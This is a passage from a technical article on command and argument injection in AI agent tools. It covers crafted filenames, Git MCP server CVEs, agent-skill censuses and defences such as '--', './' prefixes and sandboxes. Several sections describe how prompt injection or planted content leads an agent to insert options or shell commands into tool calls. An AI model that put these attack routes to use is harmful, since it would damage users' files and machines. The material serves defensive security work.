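subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", pattern, "notes"])
```

The first version joins everything into one line and gives it to a shell. The second starts `grep` directly with a list of arguments.

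| Value of `pattern` | Through a shell | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| `budget` | Searches for `budget` | Searches for `budget` |
| `final plan` | Searches for `final` in `plan` and `notes` | Searches for `final plan` |
| `$(date)` | Shell runs `date` | Searches for `$(date)` |
| `-l` | `grep` takes it as an option | `grep` takes it as an option |

The list fixes the second and third rows but not the last. A user could trigger the last case accidentally by asking where their notes mention the option `-l`. `grep` would receive `-r`, `-l` and `notes`, and would treat `-l` as an instruction to print only filenames and `notes` as the text to look for. The user would get a list of files in the current folder that contain "notes".

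The model can't reliably correct this itself. If the parameter were a filename, the model could write `./-l`, which is safe whether or not the wrapper has its own protection. But adding `./` to a search pattern changes what `grep` searches for. Adding quotation marks doesn't help either, because in an argument list they become part of the pattern. The developer has to protect the value in the wrapper, for example with the option delimiter `--`.

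### The effect of removing the shell

A list leaves argument injection open, but it removes much of the danger. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *QuoteBench*, measured this effect in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. An agent skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. The instructions usually include a command with blanks for the agent to fill in, such as a city name.

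The researchers took 200 skills that a scan had flagged as possibly unsafe. They planted a harmless test command in outside content, and an agent running GPT-4o-mini used that content to fill the gaps. The agent passed its commands to Bash, and the test command ran in 97 of the 200 cases. In 95 of those, the agent had put the test command in its own command line without quotes, so Bash ran it before the skill started.

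They then repeated the 97 cases with two tools for running commands. The test command ran in 92 cases with the Bash tool and in 10 with a tool that starts a program from a list of arguments and refuses direct requests for a shell. In those 10, the skill's own code passed the value to a shell or ran it as program code, which the agent's tool couldn't prevent.

Because the skills and the model stayed the same, the change of tool best explains the drop from 92 to 10. The original 97 out of 200 is a poor guide to today's agents, though, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The experiment also doesn't measure argument injection, because its test values were shell commands. An option would have reached the skill unchanged with either tool.

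### An option in place of a version

Argument injection can happen even without a shell. Besides the path flaws described earlier, Anthropic's Git MCP server had an argument injection flaw, CVE-2025-68144, in two of its tools. One of these tools, `git_diff`, shows how the files in a project differ from another version. The model fills in the `target` parameter, which should name a branch or a commit, and can also set how many unchanged lines to show around each change.

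Cyata published the original wrapper, whose only step was to pass these two values to GitPython, a Python library that runs Git. If the target was a branch called `main`, Git started with this argument vector:

```
argv[0]   git
argv[1]   diff
argv[2]   --unified=3
argv[3]   main
```

GitPython normally starts Git without a shell, so a semicolon or dollar sign in either value has no special effect. Git can read the number only as the value of `--unified=`, because the schema requires a whole number and the wrapper attaches it to that option. The target, however, is free text and is a separate argument.

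If the model filled in `--stat` as the target, Git would treat it as an option to summarize the changed files. Git would then have no version to compare with, so it would summarize the user's unstaged changes.

This result is harmless, but Git also has an option that writes the comparison to a file instead of returning it. When the target contained that option, Git overwrote the file named in the option if the server's account could write to it. Cyata notes that the comparison was usually empty, which left the file empty too.

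The value misread as an option was supposed to be a version, not a filename, although the option included the name of the file that was damaged. The other affected tool, `git_checkout`, also passed on its value, a branch name, without checking it.

An attacker could reach this flaw, like the path flaws, through prompt injection. GitHub rated it 6.3 out of 10 (medium), according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) gives 7.1 (high). The two scores use different versions of the scoring system, and both are based on a threat to the integrity of files rather than their secrecy.

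Cyata included the flaw in its second report to Anthropic, on 6 July 2025, and the fix followed in December. As with the path flaws, sources disagree about which version contains the fix. NVD lists 2025.12.17, but GitLab's more recent page and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (July 2026) list 2025.12.18.

### Two checks on one value

Glama's *git_diff*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, shows the repaired wrapper. It now checks the target twice before running Git:

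1. If the value begins with a dash, the wrapper refuses it.
2. The wrapper looks the value up in the repository. If it doesn't name a real Git object, such as a commit, the wrapper refuses it.

The checks give different results for some ordinary values:

| Value of `target` | Check for a leading dash | Check for a real object |
|---|---|---|
| `main`, an existing branch | Accepts | Accepts |
| `--stat` | Refuses | Refuses |
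| `mian`, a typing mistake | Accepts | Refuses |
| `notes.txt`, a file in the project | Accepts | Refuses |

The second check is stronger because it tests for what the value should be, while the first excludes only one kind of wrong value. With the first check alone, Git would find no version named `notes.txt` and compare only the file with that name. This does no harm in `git_diff`, but it isn't what the tool is for. With the second check, a developer also doesn't have to know every way Git might misread a value.

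The first check is still necessary. According to a comment in the code, it protects the wrapper even if a version name beginning with a dash exists, for example because someone has tampered with the repository's files. Git normally refuses to create a branch with such a name, but it can store branch names as filenames in the repository's hidden `.git` folder, so someone who can write there may get around that rule. The lookup would then find a real object and accept the name.

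A wrapper can also repeat the original mistake during the second check if it looks up the value with a Git command, because Git may read the value as an option. Git's manual therefore recommends putting `--end-of-options` before a name from an untrusted source. The wrapper can also avoid the problem by rejecting any value that starts with a dash before it runs the lookup.

The stronger check requires a list of valid values. A repository has a fixed set of objects at any moment, but a search pattern can be any text, so `search_notes` has no list to compare it with. A wrapper could confirm that a requested file exists, but a crafted file named `-l` would pass that check because it does exist.

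### The same mistake in other tools

Other developers have made the same mistake since Anthropic published its fix. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes a flaw in a separate Git server with a similar name. In versions up to 2.15.3, three of the server's tools accepted a Git ref without checking for a leading dash, which let an attacker write files outside the repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) gives the flaw's publication date as 4 September 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic's fix.

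`mcp-ssh` lets a model connect to other computers. According to an April 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, it passed the `ssh` program a short name for the computer to contact without marking the end of the options. `ssh` could therefore treat the name as an option and start a program on the user's own machine before making any connection.

A server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, had two related flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026) describes a tool that passed options from the model to the `kubectl` program without restricting which ones the model could use. This could expose a token that gave access to the system. The parameter was meant to hold options, so `kubectl` read them correctly, but the tool allowed options it should have blocked.

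According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-61459*, the second flaw let an attacker bypass the server's existing check for dangerous options by putting an option in the parameter for a resource's type or name. Version 3.9.0 fixed this. The developers had protected the parameter where they expected options, but any free-text parameter that becomes a separate argument can contain text that the command-line program misreads as an option.

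The Hacker News reported that in February 2026 Google fixed a flaw of the same class in the file search of its coding agent Antigravity. In this case, the misread value was a search pattern.

This table compares the argument injection cases with two command injection cases described earlier:

| Software | Misread value | A filename? | Which program misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog's GitHub workflow | Names of changed files | Yes | The shell |
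| Gemini CLI's extension installer | Pathname of the extension's file | Yes | The shell |
| Anthropic's Git server | Branch or commit | No | Git |
| The separate `git-mcp-server` | Version or other Git object | No | Git |
| `mcp-ssh` | Name of a computer | No | `ssh` |
| Kubernetes server, second flaw | Type or name of a resource | No | `kubectl` |

None of the argument injection cases in the table relied on a filename. However, a filename parameter would need the same protection and could be easier to attack. An attacker exploiting the Git flaw through prompt injection had to get the model to put an option where a version belonged. With a crafted filename, the model only has to copy the name of a file the user asked it to handle.

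### A count of unsafe agent skills

The largest count of injection flaws comes from the rest of the study by Li and colleagues, published in November 2026. In March, they collected all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry of agent skills. The skills came from 17,130 authors, and 21,580 of the skills contained executable code.

The researchers ran a program that searched the Python and JavaScript code for places where a value from the agent could reach a shell or run as program code. It flagged 848 skills. One of the researchers then examined them all by hand and confirmed a flaw in 315, or 37.1%. The main flaw could let the value reach a shell in 289 of these skills and run as program code in the other 26.

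Most of the other flagged skills were false alarms, where the search program had analyzed the code incorrectly. In another 111, the value came from a source outside the attacks the researchers were studying, such as a setting only the machine's operator controls.

This boundary wasn't always clear. A second researcher independently labelled all 848 skills and agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They differed mainly over whether the agent or the operator sets certain environment variables, so a stricter or looser rule would change the total.

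The 315 skills make up about 0.6% of the registry, or 1.5% of the skills with executable code. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers confirmed another 32 skills when they extended the search to two more types of JavaScript file, and eight more in a partial review of shell scripts. But the total also includes copies. The registry held four nearly identical versions of one travel skill, in which a script inserted text such as city names into shell commands in nine places.

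In 81 of the 844 flagged skills with an instruction file, the file included an instruction for the agent to pass material from the user or an outside source to the script with the suspected flaw. This was more than twice the rate among skills the search hadn't flagged.

A flaw in the code isn't always exploitable in practice. The researchers reproduced seven command injection flaws in a sandbox, where they supplied the input themselves, and the test command ran in all seven. Their test with a live agent included 70 skills with confirmed flaws, and the test command reached the skill's own flaw in only 10. In some of the others, the agent's shell had already run the command. In others, the agent never delivered it, a check in the skill blocked it, or a missing software package stopped the script.

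The census leaves out argument injection almost entirely. It excluded cases where a skill passes arguments to a program as a list, because no shell reads them. A skill built like Anthropic's original Git server would therefore have counted as safe.

The researchers also don't report how many of the unsafe values were filenames. The travel skill's values were city names, dates and passenger details, so a large share of the 315 may have nothing to do with files.

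### Tests of finished products

Skills often come from individual authors who publish without much review. By contrast, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tested two commercial agent products in 2025 whose developers had followed formal coding standards and security reviews. They reported the results in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

The first product helps developers fix problems reported on GitHub. Anyone with access to a project can write a report, and an owner of the project starts the product by adding a tag to one. The product's command tool accepted only programs on a fixed list and rejected some of their options. The testers still ran their own code on the machine hosting the agent, because some of the permitted programs could start others.

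This weakness is closely related to argument injection, since the damage came from features of programs whose names sounded safe. When developers permit a program, they also permit every feature they haven't banned. The developers had built their list from commands the agent often used in benchmark tests, which is a good way to find useful programs but doesn't show what else those programs can do.

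The second product lets users build chat agents and add their own tools. Users could run any code on the provider's machines, with too little separation from other systems. The testers reached the underlying machine in both products, but neither result depended on a filename.

One team's tests of two products can't show how common such flaws are, but they suggest that formal review isn't enough to prevent them. Access to the first product's code sped up the team's work, although Eykholt and colleagues believe a determined attacker could have succeeded without it.

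### How coding agents inspect commands

In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared how eight coding agents check commands for shell metacharacters before running them. The tests covered nine categories of these characters, including quotation marks, redirection and wildcards. Two agents checked for all nine, four had gaps in their checks, and two didn't check for any.

The researchers reported 15 security issues in the eight agents to the vendors. Five concerned this inspection of commands, more than any other category. Two of those five received CVE numbers and fixes.

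These results describe agents from 2025, and Lee and colleagues withheld the agents' names while the vendors dealt with the reports, so readers can't tell from the paper whether a particular agent has improved. The nine categories also don't include a leading dash, so an agent could check all nine and still run a command that treats a filename as an option.

Xie and colleagues likewise found no common approach among six coding agents. Several accept only commands from a preset list. Claude Code goes further and checks the individual subcommands, while other agents ask the user to confirm risky calls.

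### Flaws in MCP servers

Three studies from 2026 give counts for MCP servers, but their methods differ too much for a reader to combine the numbers.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) comes closest to a survey. It tested 414 servers reachable over the internet and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Authentication problems were by far the most common weakness, affecting 380 servers. Command injection was less common but reached the highest severity where it occurred. The sample leaves out servers that run only on a user's own computer, where an agent is most likely to handle the user's files.

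The other two studies started from previously reported flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) filtered 119 CVE records down to 24 that concerned MCP. Most of them involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers from CVE records and reports in public code repositories.

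Such collections can show what kinds of flaws people find, but not how common those flaws are among servers, because they leave out servers without a reported flaw. They also overrepresent the kinds of flaws that researchers look for. A crafted filename that makes a tool list the wrong folder may look like an ordinary bug, so a user who notices it may never report it as a security problem.

### Attacks with crafted filenames

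In these studies, the researchers examined code, tested products or collected reports of flaws. None of them measured how often attackers use crafted filenames against agents in everyday use. Even a complete list of vulnerable tools wouldn't show this, because attackers may ignore a flaw or exploit it without anyone noticing.

Public vulnerability catalogues don't count attacks through crafted filenames either. GCVE lists 758 vulnerabilities under CWE-88, the class for argument injection, but they cover all kinds of software, and the class doesn't distinguish filenames from branch names or other misread values. Someone would have to read the individual entries to find out which involve filenames, and the result would still be a count of flaws rather than attacks.

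## Passing filenames to programs safely

A filename can pass through a shell, an option parser and other programs before anything opens the file. Most defences protect it at only one of these points, so a safe command often combines two or three defences.

### One task in four forms

Suppose an agent has to count the lines of every file in a folder. The folder holds `budget.txt`, `final plan.md` and a file named `-w`. The program `wc` counts lines when it receives the option `-l`, and GNU (2026) lists `-w` as the option that prints word counts. The model might write any of these commands:

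```
wc -l $(ls)
wc -l *
wc -l -- *
wc -l ./*
```

They produce four different argument vectors:

| | `wc -l $(ls)` | `wc -l *` | `wc -l -- *` | `wc -l ./*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `argv[0]` | `wc` | `wc` | `wc` | `wc` |
| `argv[1]` | `-l` | `-l` | `-l` | `-l` |
| `argv[2]` | `-w` | `-w` | `--` | `./-w` |
| `argv[3]` | `budget.txt` | `budget.txt` | `-w` | `./budget.txt` |
| `argv[4]` | `final` | `final plan.md` | `budget.txt` | `./final plan.md` |
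| `argv[5]` | `plan.md` | | `final plan.md` | |

In the first command, the shell splits the output of `ls` at the space, so `wc` looks for two files that don't exist. `wc` also treats `-w` as an option. The second command keeps `final plan.md` together but still treats `-w` as an option, so it prints unrequested word counts and leaves that file out of the total. The third and fourth count the lines of all three files, and their output differs only in the `./` that the fourth prints before each name.

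Neither safe form handles an empty folder well. According to GNU's *Filename Expansion*, Bash leaves a pattern unchanged if it matches nothing, so `wc` would look for a file named `*`. With `nullglob` set, Bash removes the pattern, but then `wc` has no file to read and waits for standard input, which could leave an unattended agent stuck. The `failglob` setting suits an agent better because Bash prints an error instead of running the command.

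### Starting the program without a shell

A tool wrapper can do the same job in Python without a shell:

```
names = ["./" + name for name in os.listdir(".")]
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l"] + names)
```

`os.listdir` gets the names from the operating system, and `subprocess.run` passes each one to `wc` as a separate argument. No shell interprets the names, but the file named `-w` still needs the `./` prefix. Unlike `*`, this version includes hidden files. It also includes subfolders, for which `wc` prints an error.

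An agent whose model writes whole command lines can't easily avoid using a shell, since wildcards and pipes depend on one. A script in such an agent can keep a filename in a quoted variable, which protects the name from shell interpretation just as well as avoiding the shell would.

### The option delimiter

Many programs treat everything after the argument `--` as an operand, so using it is the standard advice for filenames that begin with a dash. In October 2024 someone reported the wildcard problem to Linux distributors as a bug in the shells. A security researcher known as Solar Designer replied that it was known behaviour and recommended `--`. In *shell wildcard expansion (un)safety*, Solar Designer (2024) explained that many programs read their options with two standard C functions, `getopt` and `getopt_long`, which stop at `--`.

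The Open Group (2024) requires standard programs that take operands to accept `--`, even if they have no options. A system may add its own options to such a program, and `--` also keeps the program from reading a script's filenames as those options.

The security company Trail of Bits recommends the delimiter for agent tools. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) advises developers to put `--` before any value that comes from a user and to keep the shell disabled. This makes the `search_notes` tool from the previous section safe:

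```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", "--", pattern, "notes"])
```

If the user asks where their notes mention `-l`, `grep` now searches for that text.

The delimiter works only if the right program receives it and gives it the usual meaning. It fails in each of these commands:

| Command | What happens |
|---|---|
| `echo -- *` | `echo` prints the two dashes along with the names |
| `find . --` | `find` stops with an error |
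| `sudo -- wc -l *` | `sudo` stops reading options, but `wc` doesn't |
| `wc -l -- -` | `wc` reads standard input instead of the file named `-` |
| `git diff -- main` | Git takes `main` as a pathname, not a branch |

Wheeler points out that POSIX forbids `echo` from supporting the delimiter. Guninski (2024) raised the `find` error in the same discussion, as an objection to Solar Designer's advice. The `sudo` mistake is easy to overlook because the line contains `--`. Oils (2020), a new Unix shell project, gives a similar example and corrects it by adding a second delimiter after the inner program's name. Here that would be `sudo -- wc -l -- *`.

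Git uses `--` to separate versions from pathnames, which is why a branch needs `--end-of-options` instead.

### The ./ prefix

Wheeler advises against relying on `--` and prefers to put `./` in front of the filename. The prefix changes the string itself, so it works whether or not a program recognises `--`. It also fixes the `wc -l -- -` case, because `./-` can only mean the file named `-`.

For wildcards, Wheeler's rule is never to begin a pattern with `*` or `?`, and to write `./*.pdf` instead of `*.pdf`. When code receives a single pathname from elsewhere, it should check the first character as early as possible:

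```
if name.startswith("-"):
    name = "./" + name
```

The condition is needed because the code may also receive absolute pathnames. These begin with a slash, so the option parser does not treat them as options, but adding `./` to `/work/app/notes.txt` would turn it into a relative pathname that points somewhere else.

The prefix works only for pathnames, not for branch names or search patterns.

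The `./` prefix can also change a program's results. According to ShellCheck, GNU `tar` stores the prefix as part of each name, so someone who searches the archive for `notes.txt` may not find it, because it is listed as `./notes.txt`. ShellCheck therefore describes `-- *` as the safer choice for `tar`. Scripts that compare names can also fail, because `./notes.txt` and `notes.txt` are different strings. A script that looks for names containing a full stop will match every prefixed name.

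### Which one to rely on

Wheeler objects that the `--` delimiter only works if people include it in practically every command, and that they forget it because the command seems to work without it. Wheeler's other objection is that some programs don't support it. Wheeler (2024) replied to Solar Designer that anyone who relies on `--` alone has to check the documentation of every program they use, whereas `./` "ALWAYS works".

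The first objection, that people forget to type `--`, applies almost equally to the `./` prefix. Oils points out that the writer has to remember either one on every line. Wheeler's method does have an advantage when code stores a pathname and uses it several times, because the code can add the prefix once, when it receives the name. With `--`, the code has to include the delimiter in every command that uses the name.

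The second objection is stronger, but it matters less in a tool wrapper than in everyday shell use. A wrapper usually runs one known program, so its developer can read that program's manual, test that `--` works, and write the delimiter into the command once for every later call. Trail of Bits gives its advice for this situation, while Wheeler mainly addresses people who write shell scripts with many different commands. Like those people, a model that writes its own shell commands has to get each new one right.

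For pathnames, the prefix is therefore the better main defence, except with `tar`. Wheeler accepts `--` as an additional measure, and using both has no drawback if the program supports `--`. For search text and other values that aren't pathnames, the wrapper can't use the prefix and has to use `--` or another method the program provides.

### Lists separated by zero bytes

Programs often pass filenames to each other as a list, and the program that receives the list has to work out where each name ends. A common way to build such a list is with `find`, which searches folders, and `xargs`, which turns a list into arguments for another program:

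```
find . -maxdepth 1 -type f | xargs wc -l
```

`-maxdepth 1` keeps `find` out of subfolders, and `-type f` selects regular files. `find` prints `./final plan.md` on one line, but `xargs` splits its input at spaces as well as line breaks, so `wc` looks for `./final` and `plan.md`. By default, `xargs` also treats quotation marks and backslashes as special characters. A program that splits only at line breaks would handle this folder correctly, but it would fail on a name that contains a line break.

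The zero byte is a safe separator because no filename can contain it. The option `-print0` makes `find` put a zero byte after each name, and `-0` makes `xargs` split only there:

```
find . -maxdepth 1 -type f -print0 | xargs -0 wc -l
```

`wc` now receives `./-w`, `./budget.txt` and `./final plan.md`, though perhaps in a different order. Many systems have had both options for years, and the 2024 edition of POSIX added them. It also added `read -d ""`, which lets a shell script read such a list one name at a time.

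A zero-byte list doesn't protect the option parser. The command above is safe from dashed names only because `find .` starts every name with `./`. This version separates the names correctly but leaves out the prefix:

```
printf '%s\0' * | xargs -0 wc -l
```

`wc` receives `-w` as a separate argument and again treats it as an option. Adding `--` after `wc -l` would prevent this.

In a very large folder, `xargs` may have to run `wc` several times, because the system limits the length of an argument list. Each run then prints its own total, and an agent could mistake the last one for the total of the whole folder. GNU's *wc* describes an option that avoids this by reading the names from a zero-byte list:

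```
find . -maxdepth 1 -type f -print0 | wc -l --files0-from=-
```

Here the argument vector contains only `wc`, `-l` and `--files0-from=-`. The filenames arrive through standard input, so `wc` doesn't look for options among them.

A model also receives filenames as a list, but zero bytes aren't suitable for text that a model or a person reads. Wheeler recommends encoding or removing control characters before displaying a name. Encoding is better for an agent, because a name with missing characters no longer identifies the file. A wrapper could return the names in JSON, which writes a line break inside a name as `\n`. The line break would then not look like the start of another name, although the model could still follow any instruction the name contains.

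### Checking what a value is

The wrapper can also check that a value is what its parameter calls for. The right check depends on the kind of value, and so does the safest way to pass it on:

| Kind of value | Check | How to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines to show | It is a whole number in a sensible range | Attached to its option, as in `--unified=3` |
| Existing file | Path canonicalization puts it inside the permitted folder | As the resolved absolute pathname |
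| Branch or commit | It exists in the repository and doesn't begin with a dash | After `--end-of-options` |
| Search text | No list of valid values exists | After `--` |

A resolved absolute pathname begins with a slash, so resolving a filename protects both the path resolver and the option parser. This works only if the wrapper passes the resolved pathname to the program. If it checks the resolved pathname but passes the original text, the program may still read a leading dash as the start of an option.

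A valid value can still be dangerous to a shell. The two attacks through Git branch names described earlier used branches that existed, and the workflows pasted their names into scripts. A lookup in the repository would have accepted both names. A program can therefore use this check in addition to passing the name in an argument vector without a shell, but not as a substitute.

### ShellCheck

ShellCheck finds many of these mistakes by examining a script's text before it runs. Stegerman (2024) posted ShellCheck's output for a script containing the line `grep text *`. It flagged the asterisk and suggested either `./*glob*` or `-- *glob*`, "so names with dashes won't become options".

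ShellCheck classes this message as "info", a level below errors and warnings, so a team whose automatic checks stop only on those two levels will miss it.

The line-counting example also loops over the output of `ls`. ShellCheck's *SC2045* warns against this and recommends looping over a wildcard instead. Its corrected example uses `*.wav`, which avoids splitting filenames but can still produce a name that starts with a dash, so Wheeler's `./*.wav` is safer.

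An agent program could run ShellCheck on each command the model writes and return any messages to the model before running the command. This would catch `wc -l *`, but Wheeler notes that such tools find only some filename problems. ShellCheck also can't check whether a correctly written command does what the user asked.

### Shell settings

Some shells can leave dashed names out of a wildcard's results. In Bash, this setting does so:

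```
GLOBIGNORE='-*'
```

In a directory containing `budget.txt`, `final plan.md` and a file named `-w`, `wc -l *` counts the lines of the first two files but silently skips `-w`. An agent asked to count the lines in every file would therefore report the wrong total. Writing `./*` instead includes the file, because its name is passed as `./-w`, which begins with a full stop rather than a hyphen.

According to GNU's manual, giving `GLOBIGNORE` any value also makes wildcards match hidden files, which they normally leave out. A command that deletes or moves `*` could then affect files the user didn't expect. Adding a second pattern, as in `GLOBIGNORE='-*:.*'`, excludes hidden files again.

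Oils enables the same protection by default in its new shell language (as `no_dash_glob` in the current documentation) but keeps the usual behaviour in its compatible mode for older scripts. The project argued that the short, common way to write a command should also be the correct one. In 2020, the Oils developer searched a large collection of public code for scripts that used `GLOBIGNORE` in this way and found none, so few people seem to have relied on the Bash version.

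Wheeler suggests such settings as a backup in case someone forgets the prefix. They affect only wildcards, so they don't help when a model copies `-w` from a listing into a command.

Bash's developers once tried to solve the problem without excluding any files. Bash 2.0, released on December 31, 1996, used an environment variable to mark the arguments that had come from wildcards, so that GNU's option-reading code could treat them as operands. Wilk (2024) recounts that the developers dropped the feature in version 2.01, in June 1997, because it "caused problems" that the release notes didn't explain. The maintainers of the GNU C library removed the last of the code in 2017.

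Solar Designer tested many shells in 2024 and found none that added `./` to wildcard results by default. A shell that started doing so would break scripts that compare the results with expected filenames. Solar Designer also worried that people who got used to a safer shell would write commands that were unsafe in other shells.

### Argument splitting on Windows

Windows doesn't pass an argument vector from one program to another. Rust's *Module process*, part of the documentation for the Rust programming language, explains that a new program on Windows receives one string and has to split it into arguments itself. For the line-counting task, the string might look like this:

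```
wc -l ./-w ./budget.txt "./final plan.md"
```

The program that starts `wc` adds the quotation marks, and `wc` removes them when it splits the string. A programmer who supplies a list of arguments usually doesn't notice this, because the language's library builds the string. Most programs also split it by the same rules, which come from the standard C library, but some use their own and may get different arguments from the ones the programmer supplied.

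Batch files, which are scripts for the Windows command shell `cmd.exe`, are the most dangerous case. If a program asks Windows to start a batch file directly, Windows starts `cmd.exe` to run it. This feature is undocumented, so `cmd.exe` can still interpret the arguments even when a programmer follows the advice to avoid the shell.

This led to CVE-2024-24576, a flaw in Rust's standard library, which did not escape arguments to batch files thoroughly enough. In *CVE-2024-24576*, Albini (2024) announced on 9 April that an attacker who controlled the arguments could run any shell command. Albini rated the flaw critical for programs that passed untrusted arguments to batch files on Windows, and said that no other platform or use was affected.

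According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-24576*, Rust 1.77.2 fixed the flaw. The library now returns an error when it can't make an argument safe, so it may reject some harmless arguments. The fix missed some ways of writing a batch file's name. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* disclosed this gap in September 2024 and rated it low severity because it arose only in unusual conditions.

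Current versions of Rust include both fixes, but Rust's documentation still warns that some characters may be impossible to escape safely for `cmd.exe`, and advises programmers to restrict untrusted arguments as much as possible. On Windows, an agent's tool wrapper is safest if it doesn't pass filenames to batch files. If it must, it should accept only names made of characters known to be harmless.

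### Lists of approved commands

Many agents keep a list of programs that the model may run without asking the user. As IBM's tests showed, approving a program also approves every feature that the developers haven't blocked. Even programs for reading and searching files may have options that write files or start other programs.

Developers can try to block the dangerous options, but Trail of Bits considers this impractical. Common programs have hundreds of options between them, some of which are harmful only in combination, and developers would have to understand them all. It calls a list without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed" and ranks the alternatives in this order:

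1. **Sandbox:** Limit what the agent's commands can reach, whatever options they contain.
2. **Validating wrappers:** If a sandbox isn't possible, give each program its own wrapper, which checks the model's values, places `--` before them and starts the program without a shell.
3. **Short lists:** Without wrappers, cut the list of approved commands drastically and review it regularly.

A wrapper is safer than a list because its developer chooses the options and the model supplies only values. It also gives the developer one place to check those values. But it protects only against mistakes the developer has thought of, as the flaws in Anthropic's Git server showed. A sandbox comes first because it can limit the damage from a mistake nobody predicted. In August, Willison (2026) called a sandbox the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

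Trail of Bits also recommends logging every command. To be useful for wildcards, the log should record the argument vector as well as the command line the model wrote.

The table below compares the defences for the shell, the option parser, the path resolver and the language model. It leaves out NUL-separated lists, which protect programs that split a list into filenames.

| Defence | Shell | Option parser | Path resolver | Language model |
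|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument vector without a shell | Protects, except with Windows batch files | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Quoted variable | Protects | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Option delimiter `--` | No protection | Protects if the program supports it | No protection | No protection |
| `./` prefix | No protection | Protects, for pathnames only | No protection | No protection |
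| Check against a list of valid values | Protects only if every valid value is safe | Protects only if no valid value begins with a dash | Protects only if every valid path is safe | No protection |
| Path canonicalization | No protection | Protects if the wrapper passes on the absolute pathname | Protects unless the path changes after the check | No protection |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

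## Limits enforced by the operating system

Quoting a filename or adding `./` protects only the command where this is done, but the operating system can set limits that cover every program that handles the file. It can block the creation of files with dangerous names, or confine the agent so that a misread name does less damage.

### The case for forbidding names

Wheeler argues that operating systems should refuse names that contain control characters, such as a newline, or that begin with a dash. The argument has four steps:

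1. Almost nobody has a legitimate use for such names.
2. Programmers will never get every program to handle them correctly.
3. The POSIX standard already lets systems refuse them, and some systems do.
4. One check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, would therefore protect every program at little cost.

To support the first step, Wheeler gives a command that counts the filenames containing control characters on a whole machine, and reports that the count is zero on most systems. Wheeler also quotes Tom Duff, who surveyed filenames while working on Plan 9, an operating system by some of the creators of Unix. Duff found that people rarely used anything except letters, digits, underscores, dots, and plus and minus signs. This is good evidence that control characters are rare, but weak evidence that leading dashes are, because Duff's list includes the minus sign without showing where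 in the name it appeared.

The second step has stronger support, because experts make these mistakes too. In 2009 BashFAQ, an online guide to shell scripting, contained an example that failed on filenames that start with a dash. Examples in the POSIX standard had the same fault.

Wheeler points out that Windows forbids control characters in filenames, Plan 9 forbids control characters and spaces, and Linux itself returns an error for some names on MS-DOS disks.

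Wheeler would let administrators choose the rules. The kernel would keep separate lists of bytes that a filename may not contain, start with or end with. It could also require valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for international text. Wheeler would ban control characters and leading dashes straight away, but expects only certain systems to ban shell metacharacters.

A ban on creating such names would cover most of the ways a stranger's file reaches an agent. Unpacking an archive, cloning a repository and saving an upload all create files, so the kernel would refuse the crafted name before the agent saw it. The ban wouldn't cover names that another machine had already written to a memory stick or shared drive. Wheeler suggests that the kernel hide such files or show their names in escaped form. A file named `-l` could then appear as `=2Dl`, because 2D is the code for a dash, and `ls *` would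 treat it as an ordinary file.

Hiding files with forbidden names is riskier than escaping the names. As with Bash's `GLOBIGNORE` setting, an agent could skip files without knowing it, and an attacker could use a forbidden name to hide a program. On a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2025) recalled removing a backdoor that had the same name as a system program except for a space at the end. Bachmeyer asked that any system that hides such files also stop any programs already running from them.

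### What POSIX adopted

In 2010, Wheeler asked the POSIX committee in *Forbid newline, or even bytes 1 through 31 (inclusive), in filenames* to require systems to ban control characters in filenames. Systems would have had to reject new names containing these characters and hide existing ones from programs. The proposal didn't cover leading dashes.

In April 2011 one of the discussion's managers narrowed the title to newlines, which had a better chance of agreement. Over the next two years, participants raised several objections:

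- **Existing files:** People might be unable to open or even delete files that already had such names.
- **Real uses:** One participant had put newlines in names because some desktop programs didn't wrap long labels, and owned an old music player full of names with control characters.
- **New errors:** Programs would face a new kind of failure, and software that didn't expect it could become less secure.
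- **Linux:** Its developers would refuse to impose such a policy in the kernel, so a major system would openly ignore the standard.

In August 2013 Wheeler offered a weaker version, in which systems "should" rather than "must" refuse such names. Programs would then still encounter them, so Wheeler also wanted the standard to add support for filename lists separated by zero bytes. By December 2022 the standard's committee, the Austin Group, was leaning towards adding it.

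The 2024 edition resembles Wheeler's compromise. It encourages systems to refuse newlines in new filenames, and it adds the zero-byte lists. But a system that accepts newlines still complies with the standard, so a programmer can't assume that names never contain them.

### Objections from Linux developers

Linux doesn't follow POSIX.1-2024's new advice against newlines in filenames. While updating Linux's manual pages, Colomar (2025) asked the developers in *newlines in filenames; POSIX.1-2024* whether they planned to follow it. Colomar expected them to say no, and suggested a note telling readers that Linux still allows newlines.

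Theodore Ts'o, a kernel developer, wasn't convinced that a newline differs from many other troublesome characters, such as the invisible zero-width space. Ts'o wrote that an optional ban would probably break some programs, and that someone would have to decide which characters it covered. Ts'o added that the kernel traditionally doesn't know which character encoding a user has chosen. In an old MS-DOS encoding, for example, the bytes for control characters can also stand for printable symbols. The developers had made one exception, so that Linux could ignore case in filenames, and Ts'o called it a headache.

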